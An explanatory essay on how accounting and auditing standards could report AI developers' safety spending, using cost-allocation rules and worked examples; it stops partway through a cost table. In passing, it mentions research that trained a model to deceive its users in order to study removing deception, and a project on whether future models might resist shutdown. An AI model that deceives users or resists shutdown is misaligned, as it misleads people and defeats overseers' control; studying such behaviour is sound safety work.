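# Financial Reporting and Assurance Standards as Ways to Disclose What AI Developers Spend on Safety

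## What a financial report contains and what an auditor checks

In financial reporting, a company publishes what it earned, spent, owns and owes, following rules that an outside body writes. An audit is an independent accountant's examination of that report. Together they give outsiders some reason to trust the company's own numbers. Companies that build advanced AI systems now also publish figures, mostly in blog posts, for what they put into preventing those systems from doing harm. A safety cost is spending that a developer attributes to preventing such harm, and no accounting standard defines it.

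Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said on September 17, 2026 that about 6 percent of the computing power (compute) it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The share was 12 percent for research that AI systems carried out themselves. Anthropic called these figures conservative because it counted compute as capability work when it served safety and capability equally. A month earlier, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had said that its new safety monitoring added about 20 percent in compute overhead, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*.

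It is hard to say whether these sums are large. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses for the first half of 2026 were $8.95 billion, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), and 6 percent of that is about $540 million. But the 6 percent applies only to research compute, while the $8.95 billion also covers running Claude for customers, and we can't tell from the total how much smaller the right base is. The 6 percent also comes from one week in July, which may not resemble the rest of the year. Finally, compute leaves out people, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports Anthropic's caveat that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power.

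On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. That is about 2 percent of a workforce of roughly 5,300, a figure that thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* takes from the company's share prospectus. Calculating what those employees cost would also require salary figures.

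The two news reports also describe the compute figure differently. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, described the 6 to 12 percent as going to "safety monitoring", which is narrower than safety work. Research into how to train a better-behaved model, for instance, is safety work but hardly monitoring. Without an agreed definition, a reader can't tell from the reports which description is right.

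### From an invoice to a published line

A company's accounts are built from records of individual events. Suppose a cloud supplier bills an AI developer $100 million (an invented figure) for a month of computing. A bookkeeper, or more likely software, enters the bill in the general ledger, the company's full record of its transactions. The entry has two sides, a $100 million expense and a $100 million debt to the supplier. It carries a code for the type of cost and usually another for the team that incurred it. An engineer's salary is similarly recorded under a pay account and her team's code, as is the value of any shares she receives as pay. If the developer buys servers instead of renting them, the purchase is first recorded as an asset, and its cost then appears on the income statement over several years as depreciation.

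At the end of the month, accountants divide the shared costs. From usage logs, they might find that $60 million of the cloud bill went to running the product for customers and $40 million to research. They record the $60 million under cost of revenue and the $40 million under research and development. Both are expense captions, the named cost lines on an income statement. If safety tests used 6 percent of the research compute, $2.4 million of the bill was a safety cost.

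That $2.4 million is now part of the research and development line, which doesn't show it separately. A large company's ledger can have thousands of accounts, while its income statement has perhaps half a dozen cost lines. Finance staff combine the accounts of all the subsidiaries, add them up into those few lines, write explanatory notes and hand the result to the auditor. Executives and lawyers then write the narrative that accompanies the accounts in the published report. Someone inside the company can still find the $2.4 million, but only if the company had set up a code for safety work and staff applied it consistently. They would also need a policy for recording the cost of a training run that made a model both safer and more useful.

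*Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites press reports that OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 showed total costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier. A reader cannot tell from the size of a payment to a cloud company what the computers were used for.

### Who writes the rules

Companies follow accounting standards when they prepare their numbers, and auditors follow separate auditing standards when they check those numbers. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private nonprofit, writes the accounting standards, known as US GAAP. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes IFRS, which companies use in most other large markets. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US government regulator, has legal authority over public companies' accounts but leaves most accounting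 detail to FASB. It writes its own rules on what a company must file and what the narrative accompanying the accounts must discuss.

Auditing standards come from separate bodies. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The PCAOB writes the standards for audits of US public companies, inspects audit firms and can discipline them. Its standards take effect only after the SEC approves them, and the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on the Auditor's Report* (2017) is an example of that process. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which auditors use in most other countries.

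A US developer that sells shares to the public in New York prepares its accounts under FASB's standards, files them under the SEC's rules and hires an auditor who follows the PCAOB's standards. None of these requirements makes anyone decide what counts as a safety cost.

### What an audit opinion says

In a short opinion, the auditor ordinarily states that the financial statements present fairly, in all material respects, the company's financial position and results in conformity with US GAAP (or IFRS). To reach this opinion, the auditor studies how the company controls its bookkeeping, traces samples of transactions back to invoices and contracts, confirms balances with banks or customers, and tests management's estimates. The auditor doesn't check every entry, and aims for reasonable assurance, which is a high level of confidence but not certainty.

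An auditor's opinion is about bookkeeping, and it applies to the financial statements as a whole rather than to each line separately. Suppose an auditor traces a $5 million payment to a contractor that attacks models to find their weaknesses. The auditor can establish that the developer owed the money and recorded the cost in the right year and under the right caption. The auditor's job does not include checking whether the contractor found any weaknesses or whether the developer fixed them.

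The audit opinion covers the accounts only "in all material respects". An error or omission is material if it could reasonably change a decision by someone who uses the accounts (US courts have a more exact legal test). When planning the work, auditors usually set a threshold in money, often a small percentage of profit, revenue or total costs. For example, one percent of OpenAI's $34 billion would be $340 million. Auditors would not apply such a threshold mechanically, since a small error can still be material if it hides a fraud or turns a loss into a profit. But a developer could put $100 million of cost under the wrong caption and the audit opinion might well stay the same, even if that was a large part of what the company spent on safety.

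Materiality also affects whether a company discloses something. Cape Fear Advisors describes it as "a judgment first and a disclosure second", and each company makes that judgment itself, with very different results. Amazon's filings put a dollar value on its stake in Anthropic. Broadcom's filing on a $29 billion guarantee mentions only "a customer", although the press release for the same financing names Anthropic. If a developer's management thinks investors would value the company the same whether its safety budget was $100 million or $1 billion, it has no accounting reason to publish the figure.

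### Four places where a number can appear

A figure for safety spending could appear on the face of the audited statements, in the audited notes, in the unaudited narrative of the same filing, or in another company publication, such as a blog post or a system card (the document a developer releases with a model to describe its tests and safeguards). The same figure would deserve much more trust in some of these places than in others. The table applies to a company with shares on a US exchange.

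| Where the number appears | Who prepares it | Who checks it | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face of the audited statements | Finance staff, under the chief financial officer | The independent auditor | If the error is material, the company corrects and reissues the accounts. The SEC and investors can take legal action, and the PCAOB can discipline an auditor who broke its standards |
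| Audited notes | The same finance staff | The same auditor, under the same opinion | The same consequences |
| Narrative of the filing | Management and its lawyers | The auditor only reads it for inconsistency. SEC staff may send questions | The company may have to amend the filing. The SEC and investors can take legal action over a material falsehood |
| Blog post or system card | Research, policy and communications staff | Nobody, unless the company arranges it | The company can correct or delete the page. Legal consequences depend on who relied on it and how |

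Both the face of the financial statements and the notes are audited, but a safety figure is more likely to appear in the notes. The face shows only a few broad lines, while the notes explain the accounting policies and break down the totals. The company would have to state in the notes what it had counted, and the auditor could test the figure against that policy. However, notes sometimes include items that the company has marked "unaudited", which the auditor's opinion does not cover.

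Anthropic's prospectus is an example of the third place. It runs to 318 pages, nearly 100 of them on risk factors, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). In it, Anthropic says it tries to mitigate catastrophic risks but that "there can be no assurance that our efforts will be successful." This properly warns investors but gives them nothing to measure. thezvi reads the prospectus as playing down Anthropic's willingness to pay real costs for safety. About a month after the prospectus became public, Amodei wrote in an essay that setbacks in launching models had led to "costly delays", as quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. That phrase also gives no amount that anyone could check against the accounts.

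Companies do not always include in their formal filings what they announce informally. Cape Fear Advisors found that CoreWeave, which rents out computing capacity, had issued a press release announcing a multi-year agreement with Anthropic, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, but that a search of CoreWeave's SEC filings for 2026 found no mention of Anthropic. A private company may publish no accounts at all. OpenAI's 2025 financial statements were audited, but the public learned their contents only because a journalist obtained them.

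### What the auditor does with the narrative

An auditor who signs a company's accounts does not vouch for the other information published with them. Under paragraph .04 of the PCAOB's standard AS 2710, as worded in *AS 2710 ARM Amendment* (2017), the auditor is responsible only for the financial information identified in the audit report and has "no obligation to perform any procedures to corroborate other information". The auditor must still read the other information and consider whether it is materially inconsistent with the financial statements.

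If the narrative is inconsistent with the accounts, the auditor first works out whether the accounts or the audit report need to change. If they do not, the auditor asks the company to revise the narrative. If the company refuses, the auditor tells the audit committee (the group of directors who oversee the audit) and considers adding a paragraph to the audit report that describes the inconsistency, refusing to let the company use the audit report in the document, or resigning. These are serious threats, and they give the auditor's duty to read the narrative some force where the narrative repeats or contradicts a number in the accounts.

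This duty provides little check on a safety figure. If a company reports $10 billion of research and development expense in its audited statements and claims in the narrative of its annual report that $2 billion of this went to safety, the auditor will find no conflict between the two. The same would be true if the company claimed $200 million or $9 billion. Only a claim above $10 billion would plainly contradict the accounts. An auditor who happened to know that the figure was wrong would have to raise it with management, but the standard does not require auditors to look for such errors.

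The IAASB's version of the rule, ISA 720, goes somewhat further. The auditor must also compare the narrative with what they learned during the audit and include a section on the other information in the audit report, but need not give an opinion on that information. A parallel standard, AU-C 720, applies to US companies outside the PCAOB's reach. O'Reilly's *AU-C 720 Other Information in Documents Containing Audited Financial Statements* lists employment data and planned capital expenditures among its examples of other information. A count of safety staff in an annual report would fit easily on that list. A share prospectus comes under a separate PCAOB standard, AS 4101. A blog post does not accompany audited accounts, so none of these standards covers it and the auditor need not read it.

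A reader can ask what a safety figure counts, whose rule defines it, who checked it, and what the company stands to lose if it is wrong. Anthropic's 6 percent figure counts research compute in one week, with ties going to capability. The rule is Anthropic's own, and Business Today notes that the company acknowledges laboratories have no standardized method for such measurements. No accounting or auditing standard required anyone outside Anthropic to check the figure, and an error would not oblige the company to restate any accounts. The checking may improve, because Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organizations and have them monitor such metrics. The evaluators would still need a definition of safety work to check the figure against.

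## Deciding which costs count as safety costs

Before anyone can check a safety figure, someone has to decide which costs belong in it. Companies already use cost accounting to work out what a product, team or project costs, so that managers can set prices and budgets. FASB and the SEC leave most of this to the companies, so a developer could apply it to safety work now, but it would be harder to agree on what counts as safety work.

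### Direct, indirect, joint and incremental costs

A direct cost is one that a company can trace to a single activity. The salary of a researcher who works only on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer) is a direct cost of safety research, provided that interpretability counts as safety research. An indirect cost, such as office rent, recruiting or payroll administration, supports many activities. Accountants usually divide indirect costs among activities by headcount or some similar measure. If a developer spends $400 million a year on these costs and safety staff make up 5 percent of its workforce, the safety share is $20 million. Headcount is a debatable measure, but the sums involved are small.

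Joint costs are much harder to divide. An oil refinery heats crude oil once and gets petrol, diesel and tar, and no measurement can establish how much of the heating bill was for the diesel. A training run that makes a model both more useful and more likely to refuse dangerous requests has the same problem. Usage logs can separate research computing from customer computing because the two run on different machines or at different hours. In the mixed training run, the same hour on the same chip serves both purposes, so any split of its cost is a convention.

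The incremental cost of safety work is what a developer spends minus what it would have spent without that work. For a contractor who only attacks models, this is the full invoice. For a mixed training run, it could be far less than half the bill, because most of the run would have happened anyway. The method is weak because nobody observes what the developer would have spent without the safety work. Sometimes a developer can estimate this by running the same system with and without its monitors. OpenAI's 20 percent overhead for safety monitoring is an incremental figure, whether or not the company measured it that way. A developer can't make the same comparison for a year of research, because it can't repeat the year without its safety team.

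### Why a delayed release never enters the ledger

Some of what developers describe as the cost of safety involves no spending. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, as quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. In an exchange with the critic Nathan Calvin, his examples included delaying the Mythos model, filtering biology requests aggressively and not selling to companies based in China. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi accepts that these choices cost Anthropic a substantial amount, but thinks that other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

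Delaying a release for safety testing has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative the developer gives up. Suppose a developer expects a new model to bring in $50 million a week and holds it back for four weeks to run more tests. Its accounts will include the invoices and payroll for the tests but not the $200 million of forgone revenue, because an accounting entry requires a transaction or other event that changes what the company owns or owes. Revenue for the quarter will be lower than it would have been, but the income statement won't show the difference.

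The $200 million is also a guess. Some customers would have kept paying for the old model, and others would have bought the new one four weeks late. A few might have left for good. Rodriguez emphasizes this last loss in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, arguing that each week a company holds back, a rival can release a better model and win over its customers, investors and researchers.

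Ordinary safety research also has an opportunity cost when computing power is scarce. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and took in $16.29 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. That is almost seven dollars of revenue for each dollar of serving cost, and the company says customers wanted more computing than it had. A dollar of computing used for safety research might therefore have earned several dollars from customers, although the next customer in the queue may pay less than the average one. The accounts would still show a cost of one dollar. Computing used to make models more capable has the same opportunity cost, but nobody describes that use as a sacrifice.

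Part of the cost of a training pause, by contrast, does appear in the accounts. OpenAI stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 to tighten security and run more tests, which Rodriguez calls expensive. A developer that pauses training may have to keep paying for its servers. Anthropic, for example, owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft large sums "regardless of actual usage", according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. The rent on idle chips would then appear under research and development, combined with the rent on chips in use. If the developer moves the chips to other work during the pause, there may be no extra cost to record.

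Forgone revenue is best left out of a safety-spending figure because it depends on a forecast that only the company can make and that it has an incentive to inflate. When a company delays a release, the length of the delay and the stated reason for it are more useful to outsiders, who can compare them with release dates.

### The main items and where they would appear

The pay of alignment and interpretability researchers would probably go under research and development, subject to the accounting definition of research. Whether it counts as a safety cost is arguable because of what "alignment" means. In 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* explained alignment as ensuring that AI systems "actually do what humans request of them", and a customer might describe a good product in the same words. The article follows Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who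 was training a version of Claude to deceive its users so that his team could find out which techniques remove the deception. Nobody would sell that model, and its safety purpose is hardly in doubt. But a colleague on the same team could be teaching Claude to follow long instructions more faithfully, and a bookkeeper who classifies costs by team would record both salaries as safety costs.

The computing that these researchers use would also go under research and development. It is easy to count but is a poor measure of how much safety work is going on, because safety research usually needs less computing than training large models. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) attributes this caveat to Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an extreme case from April 2026, in which Anthropic gave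 nine AI agents an open-ended safety research problem. The agents used about $18,000 of computing, an amount too small to show up in published accounts after rounding. Over 800 cumulative hours, they closed 97 percent of the performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week.

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could help someone do things like build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The staff time, computing and outside testers' fees would mostly count as research and development. The results matter for safety, but the developer can also use them to judge how good its product is. For example, a high score on a hacking test alerts the safety team to a risk, but it also helps sell the model to customers who want to find holes in their own software.

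Post-training is the largest joint cost on the list. It turns a model trained on a huge body of text into an assistant that answers questions, and it too belongs under research and development. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, hired workers judge a model's answers, and the developer uses those judgments to train it. Vox describes the standard techniques as ways both to improve AI and to make it safer. A worker may prefer one answer to another because it is clearer, less dangerous, or both. Even refusals have commercial value, since a bank won't offer its customers a chatbot that explains how to make a bomb.

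Misuse classifiers are smaller models that screen customers' requests and block dangerous ones. The computing they use on paying customers' requests is part of the cost of delivering the service, so it would probably go under cost of revenue. It is less clear where the cost of screening free users would go. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude used up to $640 million of computing in the first half of 2026, outside cost of revenue, and some of that may be under sales and marketing. The pay of the engineers who build the classifiers would go under research and development. The costs of one safeguard could therefore fall under three captions. The same kind of screening can also serve purposes other than safety, such as catching fraud or stopping a rival from copying the model.

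Information security costs could be spread even more widely across expense categories. The cost of protecting research computers could go under research and development, the cost of protecting the product under cost of revenue, and the cost of protecting office laptops under general and administrative expense, which covers head-office costs. Any company with valuable secrets would pay for much of this. The argument for counting it as a safety cost is that someone who steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can run the model without safeguards.

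Anthropic plans some security work as safety work. Its safety roadmap includes isolated networks under "Moonshot R&D" projects. In May 2026 it postponed the first phase of those projects to the end of September because it expected larger safety benefits from another goal. Yet Infobae's examples of what the 6 percent figure covers are alignment, interpretability and evaluations. The list may be incomplete, but it suggests that a security engineer could work on the safety roadmap and not be counted in the safety figure.

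Spending on policy staff would usually count as a general and administrative expense. These staff may lobby both for safety rules and against a costly rule. Amodei's list of Anthropic's costly choices includes SB 53, California's AI safety law, while Calvin's list of complaints includes a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law, as thezvi recounts. The same office may well have worked on both bills.

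Whether spending counts as a safety cost also depends on which harms safety work is meant to prevent. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports a $200 million commitment to work with governments on studying AI's effects on the economy and society. This commitment is a safety cost if those harms include widespread job loss, but not if they include only catastrophes and misuse.

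### One set of books, six answers

A hypothetical developer shows how much depends on these choices. Its total costs for the year are $10 billion, less than the $12.65 billion in operating expenses that Anthropic's prospectus lists for 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. The developer spends $200 million on safety staff, $150 million on the computing they use and $80 million on evaluations. It also spends $1 billion on mixed post-training, $120 million on classifiers and $300 million on security. The example leaves out policy staff.

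The staff, their computing and the evaluations come to $430 million, or 4.3 percent of total costs. Adding the full cost of the mixed items gives $1.85 billion, or 18.5 percent. The developer can choose from three main rules for allocating the mixed items, and its choice determines where the safety total falls between these two figures.

Under a main-purpose rule, the developer assigns the full cost of each item to its main purpose. Post-training is mainly meant to make the model useful, so none of its cost counts as safety spending. If the developer also decides that security mainly protects the business and that classifiers mainly prevent harm, it adds only the $120 million for classifiers.

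A proportional rule splits each mixed item according to some measurable share. If half of the post-training counts, and the classifiers and security count in full, the total is $1.35 billion, or 13.5 percent. But suppose safety examples make up a tenth of the training data and take half of the paid raters' time because they are harder to judge. The developer could defend either share, and the choice changes the total by four percentage points.

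Under an incremental rule, the developer estimates what each item would have cost without the safety work. Suppose it thinks post-training without any refusals would have cost $950 million, and an ordinary software company of its size would have spent $200 million on security. It then counts $50 million of its post-training costs, $100 million of its security costs, and the full cost of the classifiers.

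| Rule (every row includes the $430 million of dedicated work) | Post-training counted | Classifiers counted | Security counted | Total | Share of costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated work only | 0 | 0 | 0 | $430 million | 4.3% |
| Main purpose | 0 | $120 million | 0 | $550 million | 5.5% |
| Incremental cost | $50 million | $120 million | $100 million | $700 million | 7.0% |
| Proportional, a tenth of post-training | $100 million | $120 million | $300 million | $950 million | 9.5% |
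| Proportional, half of post-training | $500 million | $120 million | $300 million | $1.35 billion | 13.5% |
| Everything | $1 billion | $120 million | $300 million | $1.85 billion | 18.5% |

The main-purpose rule is the easiest to apply, but its results can change abruptly. If the developer's staff decided next year that safety had become the main purpose of post-training, the figure would rise from 5.5 to 15.5 percent with no change in spending. A proportional rule produces more gradual changes, but someone has to choose a measure and justify it over the alternatives.

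The incremental rule comes closest to measuring what most people want to know, which is how much extra the developer pays for safety, but it gives odd results. Suppose that post-training for refusals, with no attempt to make the model more useful, would have cost $300 million. The increment for usefulness is then $700 million and the increment for safety is $50 million, and the remaining $250 million is assigned to neither. A developer that discovered how to make its models safe as a by-product of ordinary training would report an incremental cost near zero, which a reader might mistake for neglect.

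### Published definitions and counts

Anthropic's 6 percent figure is the closest thing to a published count. It covers July 13 to 20, 2026, and resembles a main-purpose rule that counts ties as non-safety. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion of computing in the first half of 2026, which is a better base for converting the figure into dollars than the company's total computing bill. Six percent of that is about $356 million for the half-year. This is still rough, because some internal use isn't research and the July week falls outside the half-year. Anthropic didn't disclose its spending on safety research in its draft prospectus, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

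Two proposals from November 17, 2026 define capability work instead of safety work. Both are about "pacing", which means slowing AI progress by limiting how much computing companies use to make models more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log its computing jobs, with details such as the owner, chip type and data used, and convert the hours on different chips into a common unit. AI systems and human reviewers would then classify the jobs. Any job that improved capabilities would count as capability work, even if it also improved safety. Dean and Larsen recommend publishing the results, eventually in companies' financial disclosures.

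In their illustration, a company uses 64 percent of its computing for capability research, 4 percent for other research and 4 percent to run safeguard classifiers. The rest serves customers, feeds customer data back into training or sits idle. These numbers are made up, but they show how the choice of base matters. Other research is 4 percent of all computing but about 6 percent of research computing. Adding the classifiers doubles the share of all computing to 8 percent. "Other research" is also broader than safety, because it includes any research with minimal effects on capabilities.

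Dean and Larsen concede that capability work is hard to define crisply and that there are many edge cases. This matters little for their purpose, as long as a company can't use the exempt computing to greatly improve its models. Edge cases matter more to anyone who wants a safety figure, because the exempt research is only 4 percent of the total in their illustration, and misclassifying a few projects could change that figure by half.

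Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set out tests for a workable definition. One is that cutting the computing that counts as capability work should substantially slow AI progress, even if companies reframe their projects to escape the label. Another is that reasonable experts should largely agree on how to classify an activity, although they may disagree about how much it helps. Westover and Sheffield doubt that anyone could classify activities by their true effects, because the boundaries are too fuzzy. When in doubt, they would call an activity capability work.

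The tests of robustness and agreement would also suit a safety figure, and counting doubtful cases as capability work would give a minimum for safety spending. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, none of the invented developer's $1 billion of post-training would count as safety work. But Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that need little computing as negligible. Although that makes sense when the aim is to slow AI progress, in a measure of safety spending it would leave out the $18,000 research project and much of the payroll. A developer that used their definition would have to count people separately.

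### Whether a fixed rule is enough

A sceptic can say that no neutral definition of safety spending exists, so any published figure reflects the interests of whoever chose the definition. Two extreme definitions support this view. According to Vox, Anthropic believed in 2023 that leading on safety requires building advanced models. If one takes that literally, the whole training budget is a safety cost. Westover and Sheffield note that one could also classify all work by AI companies as capability work, which would bring the safety cost to zero. Both definitions are easy to apply, but readers would learn nothing about safety from the resulting figures.

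The usual reply is that a figure can be useful without being neutral. Accountants might spread the cost of a server over five years, although nobody knows how long it will last. Readers can still compare one year with the next because the rule stays the same. If a developer publishes its rule for deciding which costs count as safety costs and sticks to it, a rise from 4.3 to 6 percent is informative even to someone who would have counted different costs.

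This reply is right about dedicated work but weaker for joint costs. Suppose the invented developer doubles in size, to $20 billion of total costs. Its spending on dedicated safety work, classifiers and security also doubles, but its spending on post-training triples to $3 billion because post-training has become the best way to make models more capable. Under the same published rule, which counts half of post-training, safety spending goes from $1.35 billion to $3.2 billion and its share of total costs rises from 13.5 to 16 percent. The developer has followed its rule, but the share rose entirely because of work on making the model more capable.

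Anthropic's figures could drift for a similar reason. Suppose, for illustration, that AI systems used a quarter of the research computing in the July week. Safety work took 12 percent of the computing they used and 6 percent of the total, so it would have taken 4 percent of the rest. If AI systems came to use half of the computing and the 12 and 4 percent rates stayed the same, the overall figure would rise to 8 percent. Readers might conclude that Anthropic had moved resources toward safety when it had only automated more of its research.

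A fixed rule is therefore enough only if the developer also publishes the items behind the total. If the $430 million, the $1 billion and the other amounts are on separate lines, a reader who rejects the half share can apply a different one. The developer should also recalculate earlier years whenever it changes the rule, as companies often do when they change an accounting policy. Comparing two developers is harder, because each could faithfully follow its own published rule, and one might report 5.5 percent and the other 13.5 percent on identical spending. The percentages would show that they had spent the same only if both had to use the same rule.

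## Research and development expense and the breakdown of costs

Neither US GAAP nor IFRS gives developers a common rule for reporting safety costs. Both have rules for research and development expense, which would include safety researchers' pay and most of their computing costs. Those rules require companies to disclose little more than a single total. From 2027, new rules under both frameworks will require companies to break that total down, but the breakdown will not separate safety from other spending.

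### The US definition and its single total

FASB wrote the US rule in 1974, and it is now Topic 730 (ASC 730) in FASB's codification of US GAAP. KPMG's handbook *Research and development* (2025) reproduces the rule with commentary. Research means a planned search for new knowledge, in the hope that it will help to create or significantly improve a product or process. Development means turning such knowledge into a plan or design, including building and testing prototypes, whether the company intends to sell the result or use it itself.

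ASC 730 lists activities that typically count as research and development and activities that typically don't. The first group includes laboratory research, designing and testing alternative versions of a product, making research tools, and engineering work up to the point where the product is ready to manufacture. The second includes quality control during commercial production, troubleshooting, routine improvement of an existing product, adapting it to a customer's needs, market research, and legal work on patents. Research that a company carries out for someone else under contract is also excluded, because it is a cost of serving a customer. If a government paid a developer to test a model for biological risks, the developer would leave the cost of those tests out of its own research expense.

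The cost of research includes pay, outside contractors, materials and equipment, intangible assets bought from others (such as licences) and a reasonable share of indirect costs. The company records these as expenses when it incurs them, however likely the project is to succeed. The main exception is purchased items that have another use after the project. Servers nearly always do, so the company records their depreciation as research expense, rather than their full purchase price.

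ASC 730 requires a company to disclose its total research and development expense for each period covered by its income statement. It requires no other figure for the company's own research, so a developer that spent $7 billion complies by reporting only that total.

### Safety work before and after release

Most safety work on an unreleased model fits the US definition of research and development. A team that studies why models deceive their users is looking for new knowledge, which the developer presumably hopes to use to build better models. Testing a new model for dangerous capabilities resembles one of the listed activities, testing to evaluate a product. A study meant to help governments regulate other companies' models fits less well, because it may never improve the developer's own products.

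Costs become harder to classify once the model is on sale. KPMG discusses a similar problem at drug companies. Work needed to win approval for a new drug is generally research and development, and the research project is generally complete after approval. Later work may look much the same, but if it is routine or serves ongoing compliance, it may belong under selling and administrative costs or cost of sales. If it could lead to approval of a new product, it is research again. KPMG notes that these cases can take significant judgment.

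For products that need no government approval, KPMG gives the first customer's acceptance as an example of when a research project ends. The nearest equivalent for an AI model would be its release. Adversarial testing just before release would then be research and development, while the same testing a month later might count as quality control. The later tests might still count as research and development, however, because the developer is probably working on its next model by then and could say that the tests are for that model.

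So a developer could spend more on safety than its published research total, and one that moves testing from before release to after release could report lower research expense without testing less.

### When software becomes an asset

Software has its own accounting rules, which can take a cost out of the year's expenses. ASC 350-40 covers software that a company develops for internal use, which includes software that customers reach over the internet. CFO Dive lists software as a service and cloud platforms among the examples. A model that customers use through an app would probably fall under these rules, but one that they license and run on their own machines would not.

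The older version of ASC 350-40 divides a software project into stages. A company expenses the costs of the early stage, when it compares possible designs. It then capitalises most coding and testing costs, recording them as an asset and spreading them over later years. Modern software teams seldom work in such distinct stages, so FASB (2025) removed them in Accounting Standards Update (ASU) 2025-06, which amends the codification. Under the update, a company starts capitalising costs once management has authorised the project and committed to funding it, and completion is probable. Companies must apply the update to financial years beginning after December 15, 2027, and may adopt it earlier.

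Completion is not probable while there is significant uncertainty about the development work. The accounting firm Baker Tilly, in its summary of the proposed version, lists two signs of such uncertainty. The company has not yet identified the software's main performance requirements, or it keeps substantially revising them. This seems much like a large training run, whose developer may not know what the model can do until the run is over. On this reading, developers would usually still expense training costs immediately, including whatever part made the model safer. FASB expects the update to reduce capitalisation for software delivered through the cloud.

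Suppose a developer spends $30 million on more ordinary safety software, such as a system that lets staff review suspicious customer accounts. It knows how to build the system and has approved the budget, so it may have to capitalise much of the cost rather than expense it immediately. If it expects to use the system for three years, each year's expense is up to $10 million. However, the developer immediately expenses a tool it builds for a particular research project, such as a program for examining a model's internal workings, even if the tool will be useful for years.

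Anyone adding up safety costs from the accounts would therefore need to decide whether to count the $30 million in the year the developer spent it or $10 million in each of three years. The second approach matches the income statement, but the first is closer to what people usually mean by spending.

### The international rule on development costs

IFRS treats research and development as separate phases. Under IASB's *International Accounting Standard 38 Intangible Assets* (2004), known as IAS 38, a company expenses all its research. It must capitalise development costs once it can demonstrate six things:

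1. Completing the asset is technically feasible.
2. The company intends to complete it and use or sell it.
3. The company is able to use or sell it.
4. The asset will probably generate future economic benefits, and the company can show how.
5. The company has adequate technical, financial and other resources to finish the work.
6. The company can reliably measure what it spends on the development.

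If the company can't tell where research ends and development begins, it must treat the whole project as research. It also can't capitalise earlier costs retroactively. In the standard's example, a company spends 1,000 units of currency on a new production process in a year and meets the six conditions on December 1. It expenses the 900 it spent before that date and records the remaining 100 as an asset.

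Whether a safety project meets the fourth condition depends on its commercial value. A misuse classifier that a developer needs in order to sell its model to banks could meet it, because the developer can point to the revenue the classifier protects. A project to find out whether future models might resist being switched off probably could not. The developer would expense that project's costs immediately but put the classifier's later development costs on the balance sheet. Two developers with the same safety budgets could therefore report different expenses in a given year because one worked on product safeguards and the other on long-term research.

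IAS 38 requires a company to disclose the total research and development it expensed during the period. It requires more detail for capitalised items, including the additions from internal development for each class of asset. The standard's example classes, such as computer software, are broad, but a company must use smaller classes if these would give readers more relevant information. A class for safety systems could conceivably be one of these, though it would cover only the systems that met the six conditions for capitalisation.

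REACH, an EU regulation on chemical safety, came into force in stages from 2007, and companies wanted to know how to account for the cost of complying. In 2009 the committee that interprets IFRS declined to take up the question because it judged that the definitions and conditions in IAS 38 already gave enough guidance, so compliance costs got no separate category. A company that asked the same question about an AI safety law would probably get the same answer.

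### Pay, depreciation and everything else

The new US rule, ASU 2024-03, is a response to investors who had told FASB in consultations in 2016 and 2021 that income statements gave them too little detail about costs. FASB's *Income Statement—Reporting Comprehensive Income—Expense Disaggregation Disclosures* (2024) sets out the requirements. In the notes, a company must break down each expense caption that contains any of these five categories:

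- purchases of inventory
- employee compensation
- depreciation
- amortisation of intangible assets
- depletion and similar costs of oil, gas and other natural resources

FASB calls this kind of grouping natural because it sorts costs by what the company bought. The rule applies to annual periods beginning after December 15, 2026, so most companies will publish their first tables in early 2028, for 2027. It covers public companies and, according to Deloitte's *Frequently Asked Questions About ASU 2024-03 on Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses*, companies that are going public.

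The company combines the remaining expenses in each caption as "other items". It must state their total and describe them in words, with more detail for larger items, but need not give an amount for each. According to KPMG's *Disaggregation of income statement expenses* (2024), FASB itself chose the required categories, which form a short, fixed list.

The invented developer from the previous section, with total costs of $10 billion and $430 million of dedicated safety work, illustrates what the table would reveal. Suppose its research and development expense is $7 billion and it rents the computers its safety researchers use. The second column below contains the figures in the note, and the third contains figures only the developer would know.

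| Category within research and development | Published amount | Dedicated safety work included |
|---|---|---|
| Employee compensation | $1.6 billion | $230 million |
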